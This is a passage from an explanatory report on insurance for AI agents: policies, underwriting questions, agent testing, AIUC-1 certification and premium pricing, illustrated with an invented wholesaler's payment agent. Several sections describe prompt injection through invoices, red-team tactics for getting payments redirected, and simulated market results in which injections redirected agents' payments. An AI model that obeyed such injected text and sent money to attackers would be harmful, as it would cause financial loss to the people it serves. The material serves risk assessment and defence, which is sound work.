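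ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, was the first company to go live with a policy backed by this certificate. It announced the policy in February, after its agents went through more than 5,800 tests. Its one example of a loss that businesses can now insure against is an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

Suppose the wholesaler uses an ElevenLabs agent to answer its phone, and the agent tells a restaurant that it can return an oven after eight months. If the wholesaler has to honour that promise, its loss resembles the one in the example. But ElevenLabs doesn't say whether its policy would reimburse the wholesaler directly or pay only if the wholesaler made a claim against ElevenLabs. Customers can also get certificates for agents they build on its platform, and one customer did so in four weeks. The wholesaler may need such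 a certificate to get its own cover.

ElevenLabs says companies can now insure its agents "just like any other employee". That comparison isn't much help with payments, because businesses don't usually have insurance for a bookkeeper who pays a bill twice. Other insurers may not accept it anyway. Phil Dawson of Armilla, another AI insurance firm, described a commercial real estate company that tried to cover its agent as a regular employee and had to get a special policy, according to The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*

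*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a limit of $50 million for AIUC's liability product. ElevenLabs hasn't published the limit or price of its own policy and refers only to "leading insurers". The paper classes AIUC as a managing general agent, so those insurers presumably carry the risk.

Buyers should check in particular whether a policy excludes losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models. Trout, who works at AIUC, and colleagues call this exclusion the most workable approach today, since one fault could affect many policyholders. Their examples of such failures include outages, systemic defects and hallucinations (made-up output).

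That exclusion could remove coverage for the very loss that ElevenLabs advertises as covered. If a voice agent invents a refund policy, its language model may well have hallucinated. The insurer could then blame the model supplier, while the policyholder could blame its own setup of the agent to keep the claim within the policy. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the setup caused a loss. Neither AIUC nor ElevenLabs has said publicly whether the ElevenLabs policy has such an exclusion.

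### Armilla's liability cover and its link to a cyber policy

Armilla, a managing general agent in Toronto, launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 with underwriters at Lloyd's. The policy covers only third-party liability, including legal defence costs. It applies to hallucinations, model drift and other departures from the way an AI system should behave, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It is for US policyholders but covers claims worldwide.

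Armilla's limit has been $25 million per company for all claims together since January 2026, according to its *Your AI product passed technical due diligence*. The insurers backing the policy include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. Armilla doesn't publish a price or the full policy wording. It avoids covering anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health applications, The Star reports.

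If the wholesaler bought this policy, it couldn't claim for any of the three test losses, because the missing money in each case is its own, but it might be able to claim for the restaurant's $15,000. The company that operates the payment agent is a more natural buyer, though the $6,000 cap in its contract with the wholesaler would still apply.

The operator could promise more if insurance covered its promises. Armilla advises AI vendors to check whether their errors and omissions policies exclude guarantees to customers, but doesn't explain how its own policy treats them. If Armilla's policy covers such guarantees, the wholesaler could recover its whole $40,000 under a guarantee from the operator.

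In February 2026 Armilla and Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines two policies. Chaucer's policy covers breaches, ransomware, outages and technology service failures. Armilla's covers losses from AI behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred", according to Chaucer. The cyber limit is $10 million and the AI limit is $25 million or more. Because the limits are separate, a large AI claim doesn't use up the cyber cover.

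When a loss has several causes, the insurers allocate it "by harm" under rules set in advance. Suppose an attacker breaks into the operator's systems and changes its agents' instructions. The operator spends $120,000 on investigating the breach and notifying customers, and owes customers $80,000 for payments its agents then misdirected. These are three ways to divide the $200,000, ignoring deductibles:

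| Rule | Chaucer pays | Armilla pays |
|---|---|---|
| By harm | $120,000 for the breach response | $80,000 for the misdirected payments |
| By original cause | $200,000, because a break-in started it | $0 |
| In proportion to limits of $10 million and $25 million | about $57,000 | about $143,000 |

The first row is a guess at how the rule would work, because Chaucer and Armilla haven't published the details. The operator receives $200,000 in all three rows, but with a rule agreed in advance, it shouldn't have to wait while two insurers argue.

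Armilla and Chaucer could still dispute who covers a loss caused by prompt injection, such as hidden text in an invoice. Armilla might argue that it is a cyber event and Chaucer should pay, while Chaucer might argue that it isn't and Armilla should. The allocation rules help only if they settle whether prompt injection counts as a cyber event. Zhu considers Vanguard AI the clearest public answer so far to disputes between policies, but notes that it is more complex to arrange.

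### A guarantee of measured performance

Munich Re, a German company that sells both insurance and reinsurance, has offered cover for AI performance since 2018, when it insured a fraud detection model. Its product, aiSure, doesn't require anyone to be legally at fault. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it comes in three forms:

- Contractual liabilities cover is for AI vendors. The vendor guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re funds the compensation if the AI falls short.
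- Own damages cover is for companies that use AI. For example, a carmaker could insure itself against an AI inspector that lets too many faulty cars through.
- General liability cover is for lawsuits, such as a claim that an AI hiring tool discriminated.

In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began offering AI developers and vendors cover based on Munich Re's aiSure, with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Mixides (2026), *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The policy pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, told The Royal Gazette that the company sets the target for each risk based on the model and the guarantee the vendor has given. Neither company publishes prices, but Munich Re says the premium depends on how good the model is and how stable its performance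 is.

This design has a weakness called basis risk, the gap between what the policy measures and what the customer loses. Suppose the wholesaler has 1,000 invoices a month, and the operator guarantees that its agent will handle 99.5% of them correctly. The operator promises $1,000 for every tenth of a percentage point below that.

| Month | Invoices handled wrongly | Accuracy | Money lost | Compensation |
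|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 99.9% | $40,000 | $0 |
| April | 12 | 98.8% | $240 | $7,000 |

In March the agent's only mistake is the $40,000 duplicate payment, so it easily meets its target. In April it makes a dozen trivial mistakes and the wholesaler profits. The operator could measure accuracy by value instead. If the March invoices total $2 million, the duplicate reduces accuracy to 98% and the compensation is $15,000. April's compensation falls to zero. This narrows the gap between compensation and losses, but the wholesaler still bears $25,000 of its March loss.

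Compensation can also be based on actual losses instead of a scale like this. In Munich Re's fraud detection example, the vendor guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the payout equals the loss from any fraud it misses. This removes most of the basis risk, but someone then has to establish the size of each loss, which reduces the advantage of a simple target.

Any version of the guarantee needs a reliable count of errors. An agent that mistakes a duplicate invoice for a new one will probably record both payments as correct, so the count has to come from another source, such as a monthly check against suppliers' statements. The guarantee should also specify whether it includes errors caused by an attacker.

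Munich Re says this kind of insurance suits frequent, small losses. It would work better for an agent that often miscalculates small refunds than for one that occasionally sends $40,000 to a bankrupt supplier.

### Endorsements and small-business add-ons

In October 2024, AXA XL introduced a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy. According to Zhu, it covers data poisoning (corruption of a model's training data), infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act. These risks mainly concern companies that develop their own models. The endorsement would add little for the wholesaler, which rents an agent built on someone else's model. The main cyber policy's exclusions also still apply.

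HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. It covers businesses that use AI against lawsuits over injury, property damage or advertising harm. ISO's new exclusion removes broadly the same harms from general liability policies, so HSB's cover could replace some of what a small business loses when its insurer adds the exclusion. If the wholesaler's agent bought a faulty mixer that gave a cook an electric shock, this would be the most relevant of the new products, though it wouldn't replace money the agent paid out. HSB sells the cover through partner insurers as an add-on, subject to regulators' approval, so it may not be available in every state or from every insurer.

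Other products also extend existing policies. Vouch, a managing general agent, attaches AI cover to errors and omissions policies for startups, including cover for hallucinations, biased decisions and regulatory investigations. Founder Shield, a broker, adds "AI malfunction and hallucination" to professional services policies. The Star reports that the cover can extend to harm such as an AI ordering too much inventory, for a higher premium. These policies cover losses that technology causes to the policyholder's clients, so the wholesaler with the unwanted mixers would probably benefit only if its agent's operator had the policy.

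Google Cloud customers can get an AI endorsement through a programme whose insurers include Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re. Leung and colleagues found that the programme's public materials named no individual AI risks, so they classed its cover for each risk as silent, even though the product is sold as AI insurance. Apollo, an insurer at Lloyd's, concentrates on autonomous systems and has a programme with the broker Marsh for Uber's autonomous vehicles.

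### Terms side by side

"Not stated" means that the companies' public descriptions don't settle the point. The policy itself may do so.

| Product | Trigger | Policyholder's own losses | Claims by others | Limit | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | Yes, including some lost payments | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| AIUC policy for ElevenLabs | Failure of a certified voice agent | Not stated | Yes | Not stated; AIUC offers up to $50 million | Unnamed insurers |
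| Armilla | Hallucination, drift or other unexpected AI behaviour | No | Yes | $25 million | Lloyd's underwriters, including Chaucer |
| Vanguard AI | As Armilla, plus cyber events and technology failures | Cyber losses only | Yes | $25 million or more for AI, $10 million for cyber | Chaucer and Lloyd's underwriters |
| Mosaic with aiSure | A missed accuracy target | No, but Munich Re offers this separately | Yes, under the vendor's guarantee | 15 million euros or dollars | Mosaic and Munich Re; split not stated |
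| AXA XL endorsement | Data poisoning, usage-rights infringement or an AI Act violation | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | AXA XL |
| HSB add-on | A lawsuit over injury, damage or advertising | No | Yes | Not stated | HSB or its partner insurers; split not stated |

None of these products has a published price. The closest available figures are for standalone AI liability policies from Munich Re, Armilla and several startups. PYMNTS, citing *The Information*, reports annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars and limits from $2 million to $50 million.

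Few exclusions are publicly known, either. Armilla's refusal to cover medical diagnostics and mental health applications is a choice about which customers to accept, and may not appear in the policy. Launch announcements don't mention exclusions, but the policies may still have them.

### The three losses under each product

Suppose the wholesaler has Cowbell's policy, HSB's add-on and a cyber policy with AXA XL's endorsement, while the operators of its agents have the other products. This is how each would probably treat the wholesaler's missing money:

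| Product | Duplicate payment, $40,000 | Refund outside policy, $9,000 | Redirected payment, $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | Likely if the payment lacked a required approval; otherwise not stated | Likely, if the agent exceeded its written authority | Likely, as a loss through manipulation |
| AIUC | Not stated | Possible if the agent gave wrong information; not stated if it only sent the money | Not stated |
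| Armilla or Vanguard AI | Only what the operator owes, here up to $6,000 | Only what the operator owes | Only what the operator owes; a dispute over "cyber event" is possible |
| Mosaic with aiSure | Only if the agent misses its target | Only if the agent misses its target | Not stated whether attacks count |
| AXA XL endorsement | No | No | No, though the main cyber policy might pay |
| HSB add-on | No | No | No |

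Cover for the refund depends on whether the agent sends the money or only promises it. If the agent sends $9,000, the wholesaler has lost its own money and faces no claim from anyone else. If the agent promises $9,000 and the wholesaler refuses to pay, the restaurant can bring a claim, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada. A liability policy might then pay for the wholesaler's defence, but it might not pay the refund, because insurers often argue that returning a customer's money isn't damages.

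Cowbell's policy would also be easier to use if the agent's limits were in writing. The $9,000 refund would be a clear breach of the agent's authority under the instruction "Refund up to $500 within 30 days of purchase, and send everything else to a manager," but not under an instruction to "keep customers happy."

Both Cowbell's policy and the wholesaler's crime policy might cover the redirected payment, the latter as computer fraud. Vanguard AI has rules for dividing a loss between its own two policies, but there are no comparable rules for dividing one between Cowbell's policy and another insurer's crime policy. Before buying, the wholesaler should ask both insurers which of them would pay first.

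Leung and colleagues argue that for some attacks, a business should change its agent before it looks for insurance. They consider an agent especially exposed to data theft if it can access private data, read material from outsiders and communicate with the outside world. A payment agent usually has all three abilities. In June 2026 they found no product that expressly covered or excluded this combination, and they recommend removing one of the three. For instance, one program could read invoices and pass only the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number to a second program, which would make payments using account details already on file. Text hidden in an invoice would then never reach the program that can send money.

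Buyers should also check which agents a policy covers. Leung and colleagues found no explicit cover for "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without the company's approval. If the bookkeeper connected a personal AI assistant to the wholesaler's bank account, the wholesaler might not be covered by any of these policies.

### Launches, sales and claims

Much of the public information about these products comes from the companies selling them, and several say they were first. These claims can all be true if each company defines its product narrowly enough. Munich Re dates its first AI policy to 2018. Armilla (2025) called its policy pioneering, and ElevenLabs called its cover the first of its kind. Klaimee, a startup, says it has the first errors and omissions cover built for AI agents.

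Leung and colleagues checked each product's public description against their list of 55 AI threats, counting a threat as covered if the description named it or was broad enough to include it. AIUC's cover appeared to include 44 threats, Armilla's 30 and aiSure 12. They warn that these counts reflect what companies claim in public, not what a policy would pay, and that counts based on actual policy wording would be substantially lower. aiSure has the lowest count but has been on sale the longest of the three. A narrow policy with a measurable trigger may be worth more to a buyer than a broad one whose wording is not public.

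Evidence of sales is limited. ElevenLabs is a named customer with a policy in force. Munich Re says it has insured AI companies in a range of industries, but doesn't say how many. Testudo, which sells AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's insurers, began underwriting in January 2026. None of these companies appears to have published how many policies it has sold or how much it has collected in premiums.

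There is more evidence that businesses are interested. In a Geneva Association survey that Armilla cites, 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers saw a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Their answers didn't commit them to buying it, so the survey can't show how many would pay the premium. Forecasts of the market's size are even less useful because they differ so widely. AIUC's chief executive predicted a $500 billion market by 2030, while Deloitte projects that global AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion by 2032, about 1% as much.

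In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had experienced losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. This doesn't show that the losses were insured or that AI agents caused them. No insurer seems to have publicly described paying a claim for money that an AI agent sent by mistake.

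## Question and test the applicant

Before an insurer offers the kitchen wholesaler a policy, its underwriter has to estimate the expected loss, which is the number of claims likely in a year multiplied by their average cost. If the payment agent causes a $40,000 claim about once every ten years, the expected loss is $4,000 a year. The underwriter can question the wholesaler about the agent and have someone test it.

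Insurers don't seem to have a standard application form for AI agents yet. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies such as the Lloyd's Market Association to write one. Insurers also differ in how much attention they give AI. In December 2025, Hurley reported in *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* that Coalition recommended ten controls to reduce AI risk, starting with human oversight, while the cyber insurer At-Bay deliberately included nothing specific to AI in its policies.

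### Questions about a payment agent

Zhu and Trout et al. both list things an underwriter should find out about an agent. For an agent that pays invoices, the underwriter could ask the questions in this order. The figures are invented.

1. What may the agent pay, to whom and up to what amount? The wholesaler's agent can pay any invoice of up to $50,000 without approval and has no daily limit, so ten bad payments could cost $500,000. A daily limit of $100,000 at the bank, where the agent can't change it, would cap the loss on any one day. The choice of payees affects how much money comes back, because a regular supplier has more reason than a stranger to return a mistaken payment. Zhu considers permissions like these especially important for pricing.

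2. Which actions need approval? Approval prevents losses only if someone actually reads the payments. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often people overrule the agent. If the bookkeeper has approved 3,000 payments in a row, either the agent is excellent or the bookkeeper has stopped looking. The underwriter could find out by asking the wholesaler to slip in a few false invoices.

3. Does the agent read material from outsiders? An agent that opens suppliers' invoices can encounter a prompt injection, while one that works only from the wholesaler's own order records is much less exposed. Defences also vary. Some filters try to recognise hostile text, and a creative attacker can get past them. Designs such as CaMeL separate the instructions an agent follows from the data it reads, which gives a firmer guarantee. Trout and colleagues want prices to reflect the difference.

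4. Who can change payee details? One false account number can redirect every later payment to that supplier. If the wholesaler owes the supplier $40,000 a month and the supplier complains after two missing payments, the loss is $80,000. The agent may need to use account details, but it rarely needs to edit them. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security told Hurley that an agent working for a chief financial officer shouldn't have all of that officer's access.

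5. What does the system log? A log won't prevent the first bad payment, but it can help someone notice before the tenth. It can also support a claim against the agent's operator. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommends recording what the agent read, which tools and permissions it used, who approved its actions and what happened. It advises treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified, because that account may not match what the model did.

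6. How fast can someone stop the agent and reverse its payments? Suppose it starts sending instant payments to the wrong account on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning. Even with the $100,000 daily limit, it could lose $400,000 over the four calendar days. An alert that reaches someone on Friday would keep the loss to $100,000. If the bank can't recall a payment, collateral might replace it. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal under which companies that provide AI services would have to post collateral before accessing customers' funds.

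7. Who is responsible for the agent? Trout and colleagues think the answer is among the most useful things an underwriter can learn, and would ask about that person's knowledge, powers and record. The underwriter also needs to know who can change the settings, because a change like the finance director's higher approval threshold could make an accurate application form misleading within a week. AIUC lists changes to approval thresholds, transaction authority and the model itself among those that should prompt a new assessment.

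The answers may also be wrong from the start. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, by misunderstanding or on purpose, and can lose their cover as a result. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer sought to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The customer agreed to the cancellation. The wholesaler should therefore attach evidence, such as the bank's confirmation of the daily limit, instead of answering from memory.

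### The rule of two

Question 3 matters so much because nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends limiting the damage until models can reliably detect and refuse these attacks. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in the same session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
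- It can change things outside itself or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check.

The wholesaler's agent has all three abilities, since it reads invoices from outsiders, sees bank details and sends payments. The wholesaler could remove the first by having suppliers enter an order number and an amount in an online form with fixed fields, so that the agent never opens an invoice. Accepting invoices only from known suppliers would be weaker, because criminals can take over a supplier's email account or imitate the supplier convincingly, as they did with Mississippi Silicon.

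The second ability is hard to remove. Suppose the wholesaler hides its suppliers' account numbers from the agent but still lets the agent tell the bank where to send money. An attacker can put a new account number in the invoice. The wholesaler's bank account is also a sensitive system, so the agent would have to lose access to that too, and then it couldn't pay anyone.

The third option is to let the agent prepare payments and have the bookkeeper send them. This is probably the easiest to introduce, but it depends on the bookkeeper checking carefully, and Meta warns that people may confirm an action blindly. The wholesaler could also adopt Leung and colleagues' design, in which one program reads invoices and another pays them. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but the money would go to the account on file for the real supplier.

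Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against honest mistakes. An agent that reads invoices only through a fixed form can still pay the same $40,000 bill twice. An underwriter who learns that the wholesaler follows the rule should lower the estimate for the redirected payment in scenario C, but not automatically for the duplicate payment in scenario A.

### Four ways to test an agent

Trout and colleagues describe four methods of testing. The payment tests here are invented examples.

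| Method | What it measures | A test for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How the agent compares with others on standard tasks | Several companies' agents process the same 500 sample invoices |
| Performance evaluation | How often the agent fails in its normal working conditions | The wholesaler's agent processes 2,000 of its old invoices, including 40 duplicates |
| Red teaming | What a determined attacker can make the agent do | Testers try to get money sent to their own account |
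| Chaos testing | How the system copes when part of it fails | The bank accepts a payment but its confirmation never arrives, and testers watch whether the agent pays again |

A benchmark helps an underwriter compare applicants quickly, but its sample invoices may be much tidier than the wholesaler's. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks less useful for pricing a particular agent. Agents built on the same model can have different safeguards, so the performance evaluation should use the wholesaler's own settings, with a test account in place of the real one.

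Red teaming is most useful for estimating how bad a loss could be. If testers can redirect a single $50,000 payment but the bank blocks the next one, the underwriter has some evidence that an attack would cost about $50,000. Testers should also keep trying over a long exchange, because a model that refuses a request in the first message may comply by the tenth. For example, they could pose as a supplier and send friendly emails for two weeks before asking the agent to update the supplier's bank details. Even if the testers fail, a more skilled attacker may succeed.

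Chaos testing can reveal problems that ordinary invoices and attackers would not. In a system with two agents, testers could make the first report that a false invoice matches an order, then see whether the second pays it. Trout and colleagues would check whether the system corrects itself, stops safely with an alert, or lets the error spread.

Thorough testing can cost more than a small policy earns, such as $20,000 to test an agent for a customer that pays $8,000 a year. The insurer could instead test the operator's product once, use the results for all the operator's customers, and ask each customer about its own limits and approvals. Trout and colleagues expect automation to make assessments cheaper, as it has in cyber insurance, where software can scan an applicant's defences from outside within minutes.

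### Purchases in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, tested agents that spend simulated money. They built an artificial market in which customer agents looked for restaurants and home-improvement services, negotiated with business agents and paid them. The first experiments had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The researchers also had some businesses use manipulative tactics, including fake credentials and prompt injections.

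The results depended heavily on the model. When the customer agents used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4b, prompt injection redirected all of their payments to the malicious businesses. None of the tactics affected the choices of agents using Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally resistant, except to strong prompt injections.

Agents also made poor choices when nobody attacked them. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. An insurance policy probably wouldn't cover this, because the customer received what the agent ordered, but it could be expensive for a wholesaler whose agent chooses suppliers.

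These models are older than the ones companies are likely to use at the end of 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. The gap between the models is more informative. If the wholesaler's operator switched to a cheaper model, the agent could become much easier to deceive while the wholesaler's answers about limits and approvals stayed the same.

### From a failure rate to a claim rate

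The researchers put the attackers in that market, so a failure rate of 100% there doesn't mean that every insured customer would make a claim. To estimate how often a real business will claim, an underwriter also needs to know how often its agent will meet such attackers and what happens after the agent fails.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays 2 of the 40 duplicates in its performance evaluation, a failure rate of 5%. The underwriter might then reason as follows, with invented figures:

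| Step | Result per year |
|---|---|
| The wholesaler receives 12,000 invoices | 12,000 |
| One in 400 is a duplicate | 30 duplicates |
| The agent pays 5% of them | 1.5 duplicate payments |
| Suppliers return the money nine times out of ten | 0.15 losses |
| One loss in five exceeds the $10,000 deductible | 0.03 claims |

That is one claim about every 33 years. An agent with the same test score could produce ten times as many claims at a business whose suppliers never return money.

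The 5% failure rate is also uncertain because the test included only 40 duplicates. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If all the other figures are right, that means between one claim every 270 years and one every ten years. Even if the agent had caught all 40 duplicates, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

Attacks are harder to estimate because attackers choose their targets. If a red team succeeds with 10% of its prompt injections, the underwriter still doesn't know whether the wholesaler will receive one malicious invoice next year or a thousand. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it to all of the operator's customers. The red team's average success rate is then a poor guide, because the attacker will use only the wording that worked.

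Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data", partly because the scores are available now and describe the current system, while records of past claims are scarce and may describe obsolete ones. That is a good reason to test, but the underwriter should record the assumptions used to predict claims from scores and correct them as real claims come in. A score also applies only to the version tested, so a new model or new instructions may require another test.

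### What AIUC-1 requires

An underwriter could rely on a certificate instead of arranging its own tests. AIUC-1, the certificate behind the ElevenLabs policy, is a standard specifically for AI agents. Its July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many of the requirements, such as preventing copyright violations or the misuse of AI to build weapons, have little to do with payments.

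The standard divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". AIUC describes some of the latter as supplemental, and some whole requirements are optional. This is how the text compares with the seven questions:

| Question | What AIUC-1 includes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and limits | Approved tools only, with rate limits and transaction caps | The size of the caps |
| Approval | Human approval for sensitive actions, as a "may" | Whether anyone approves payments |
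| Outside material | Attack tests at least quarterly, and monitoring for prompt injection | Whether the agent follows the rule of two |
| Payee details | Limits on data access and unauthorized actions | Who can edit a bank account number |
| Logs | Inputs, processing steps and outputs | The full chain of an agent's actions, which is a "may" |
| Stopping and reversing | An optional requirement that users can intervene | How fast the agent stops, and whether payments are reversible |
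| Responsibility | A named person to approve each important change to the system | Who controls the customer's own settings |

The requirement most relevant to payments is an outside test, at least every three months, of the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The testers try to make the agent take forbidden actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role. The test report lists the pass criteria, the failures, the repairs and the results of a second test. Such a test could catch the wholesaler's customer service agent refunding $9,000 for an eight-month-old oven, but it might miss the duplicate invoice, because the payment agent is supposed to pay invoices.

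Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026), written by a manager at the audit firm Schellman. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and helps to close them, then runs the technical tests. An outside firm audits the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, says the tests involve thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. BSI, the British standards organisation, also carries out audits. Sensiba has announced its provisional accreditation, which becomes full once the firm completes an audit under observation.

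AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and auditors reassess the controls once a year. The standard also changes quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, AIUC merged two requirements into others. An underwriter should therefore check which release a certificate refers to and ask for the latest quarterly results, since the annual certificate doesn't include them.

The certificate may also cover less than the wholesaler needs. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. An operator could certify its refund agent and leave out its payment agent. Even if it certified both, the auditors wouldn't normally examine the wholesaler's $50,000 threshold. AIUC itself tells financial institutions that a supplier's certificate doesn't prove they have set up a particular agent properly.

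### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, considers this the scheme's most consequential problem, and credits Zack Korman with the argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC also helps applicants fix shortcomings before testing them, so a failed test could reflect badly on its own advice.

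The auditors are a partial check because they are separate companies. But the vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Audit firms also depend on AIUC for their accreditation, whereas outside accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to test well, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This would be a strong reply if AIUC paid the claims with its own money. It would then differ from a rating agency, which loses nothing directly when a bond it rated highly defaults.

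But AIUC appears to be a managing general agent, and other insurers carry the risk. Such firms usually earn a commission on the premiums they bring in. Suppose AIUC sells policies for $1 million in premiums and keeps 20%, or $200,000. Before their other costs, the insurers make $400,000 if good testing holds claims to $400,000, and lose $400,000 if careless testing lets claims reach $1.2 million. AIUC earns the same commission either way, and easier tests might increase its income by attracting more customers.

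AIUC has a stronger incentive to test well if its pay depends on claims. If it received a quarter of the insurers' profit as a bonus, it would earn $300,000 in the good case and $200,000 in the bad one. The incentive would be stronger still if it paid a fixed share of each claim. AIUC doesn't seem to have published how its insurers pay it, so outsiders can't judge how much it would lose from a bad certificate.

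Insurers can stop backing a managing general agent such as AIUC if its customers make too many claims, and AIUC would then have no policies to sell. But serious losses from AI agents may be rare, so a weak test could go unnoticed for several years while AIUC keeps earning commissions.

The founders' reply is weakest when a company gets a certificate without buying AIUC's insurance. Zeltser says the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified would be customer demand. If the wholesaler's operator got only the certificate and the wholesaler bought its policy from Cowbell, a bad certificate could lead to a claim on Cowbell's policy but none on AIUC's.

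AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in certification and warns that relying on a few testing companies can create false confidence across many businesses at once. An insurer can protect itself by asking for the full test results and repeating some of the tests. To test the wholesaler's agent, the insurer could choose 40 duplicate invoices and send them while the approval threshold is $50,000 and the bookkeeper is on holiday.

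## Calculate the premium and allow for shared failures

After questioning and testing an applicant, an underwriter has estimates of how often its agent fails and what a failure costs. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for turning these estimates into a price:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms multiply to give the expected loss. The next three adjust it, and the divisor adds the insurer's profit.

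| Term | What it measures | Where an estimate can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The average cost of one failure | Past incidents, claims for similar human mistakes, simulated attacks |
| Probability | The chance of failure each time the agent acts | Tests in normal working conditions and, later, claims records |
| Exposure | How much the agent does in a year | Payment records or computing usage |
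| System | Features and safeguards that make losses more or less likely | Questionnaires, audits and tests |
| Sector | The risks of the industry the agent works in | Regulation and past losses in that industry |
| Accumulation loading | The chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders | Records of shared suppliers, disaster scenarios and judgement |

Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic and don't suggest values for its terms. The formula has only one severity and one probability, so an insurer has to calculate the expected loss for each kind of failure and add the results.

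Severity is easiest to estimate for mistakes that people also make, since a duplicate payment costs the same whether a bookkeeper or an agent sends it. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record costs in dollars, so insurers will rely mostly on their own claims files. Zhu suggests borrowing figures from cyber, media liability, and errors and omissions claims.

Probability is harder to estimate because claims records are scarce. But insurers have priced a new technology with very little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude, while a government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. However, reactors change slowly, whereas an AI agent may be running on a new model within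 months.

The system factor covers features that matter but are hard to express as a failure rate, such as poor logs. An underwriter has to avoid counting the same weakness twice. If the failure probability came from testing an agent that doesn't check for duplicate transactions, raising the system factor because that check is missing would charge for the same weakness again.

### Payments measure exposure better than revenue

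Insurers often measure exposure by a company's revenue or size. Suppose a hotel group and a boatbuilder each have revenue of $50 million, so a price based on revenue would be the same for both. The hotel group's agent makes 200,000 payments a year, while the boatbuilder's makes 2,000. If one payment in 10,000 is an error that nobody catches, the hotel group will have about 20 such errors a year and the boatbuilder about one every five years.

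The number of payments can also change when revenue doesn't. Trout and colleagues report, from data they call anecdotal, that AI usage typically jumps when a company moves from a trial to normal operation. If the hotel group started with a trial of 5,000 payments a year, its expected errors would rise fortyfold when the agent took over the rest. An insurer could charge a deposit and adjust the premium at the end of the year, as it does in workers' compensation, where the premium is based on payroll. Munich Re already prices its aiSure guarantee by volume, according to Leung and colleagues.

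Trout and colleagues want model suppliers to tell insurers how much each policyholder uses their models. For a payment agent, bank records are probably a better measure, because a wordy agent can use more computing without paying more bills.

Losses may not rise in proportion to usage, though. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company found that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 350% a year. Reported incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over the period. The company warns that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions, but they are a reason not to double a premium automatically when payments double.

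Payment volume is a weaker guide to fraud, because a fraudster may need only one payment. The size of a fraud depends more on how much the agent can send before someone stops it.

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated an insurer that ignores such differences and charges every user of an AI product the same price. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some that used agents for financial operations underpaid by up to $55,000. Adverse selection then pushed the flat price towards the cost of insuring the riskiest customers. The researchers calculated the losses from rules, not insurers' claims, and don't present the amounts as real insurance rates.

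### An invented premium for 200,000 payments

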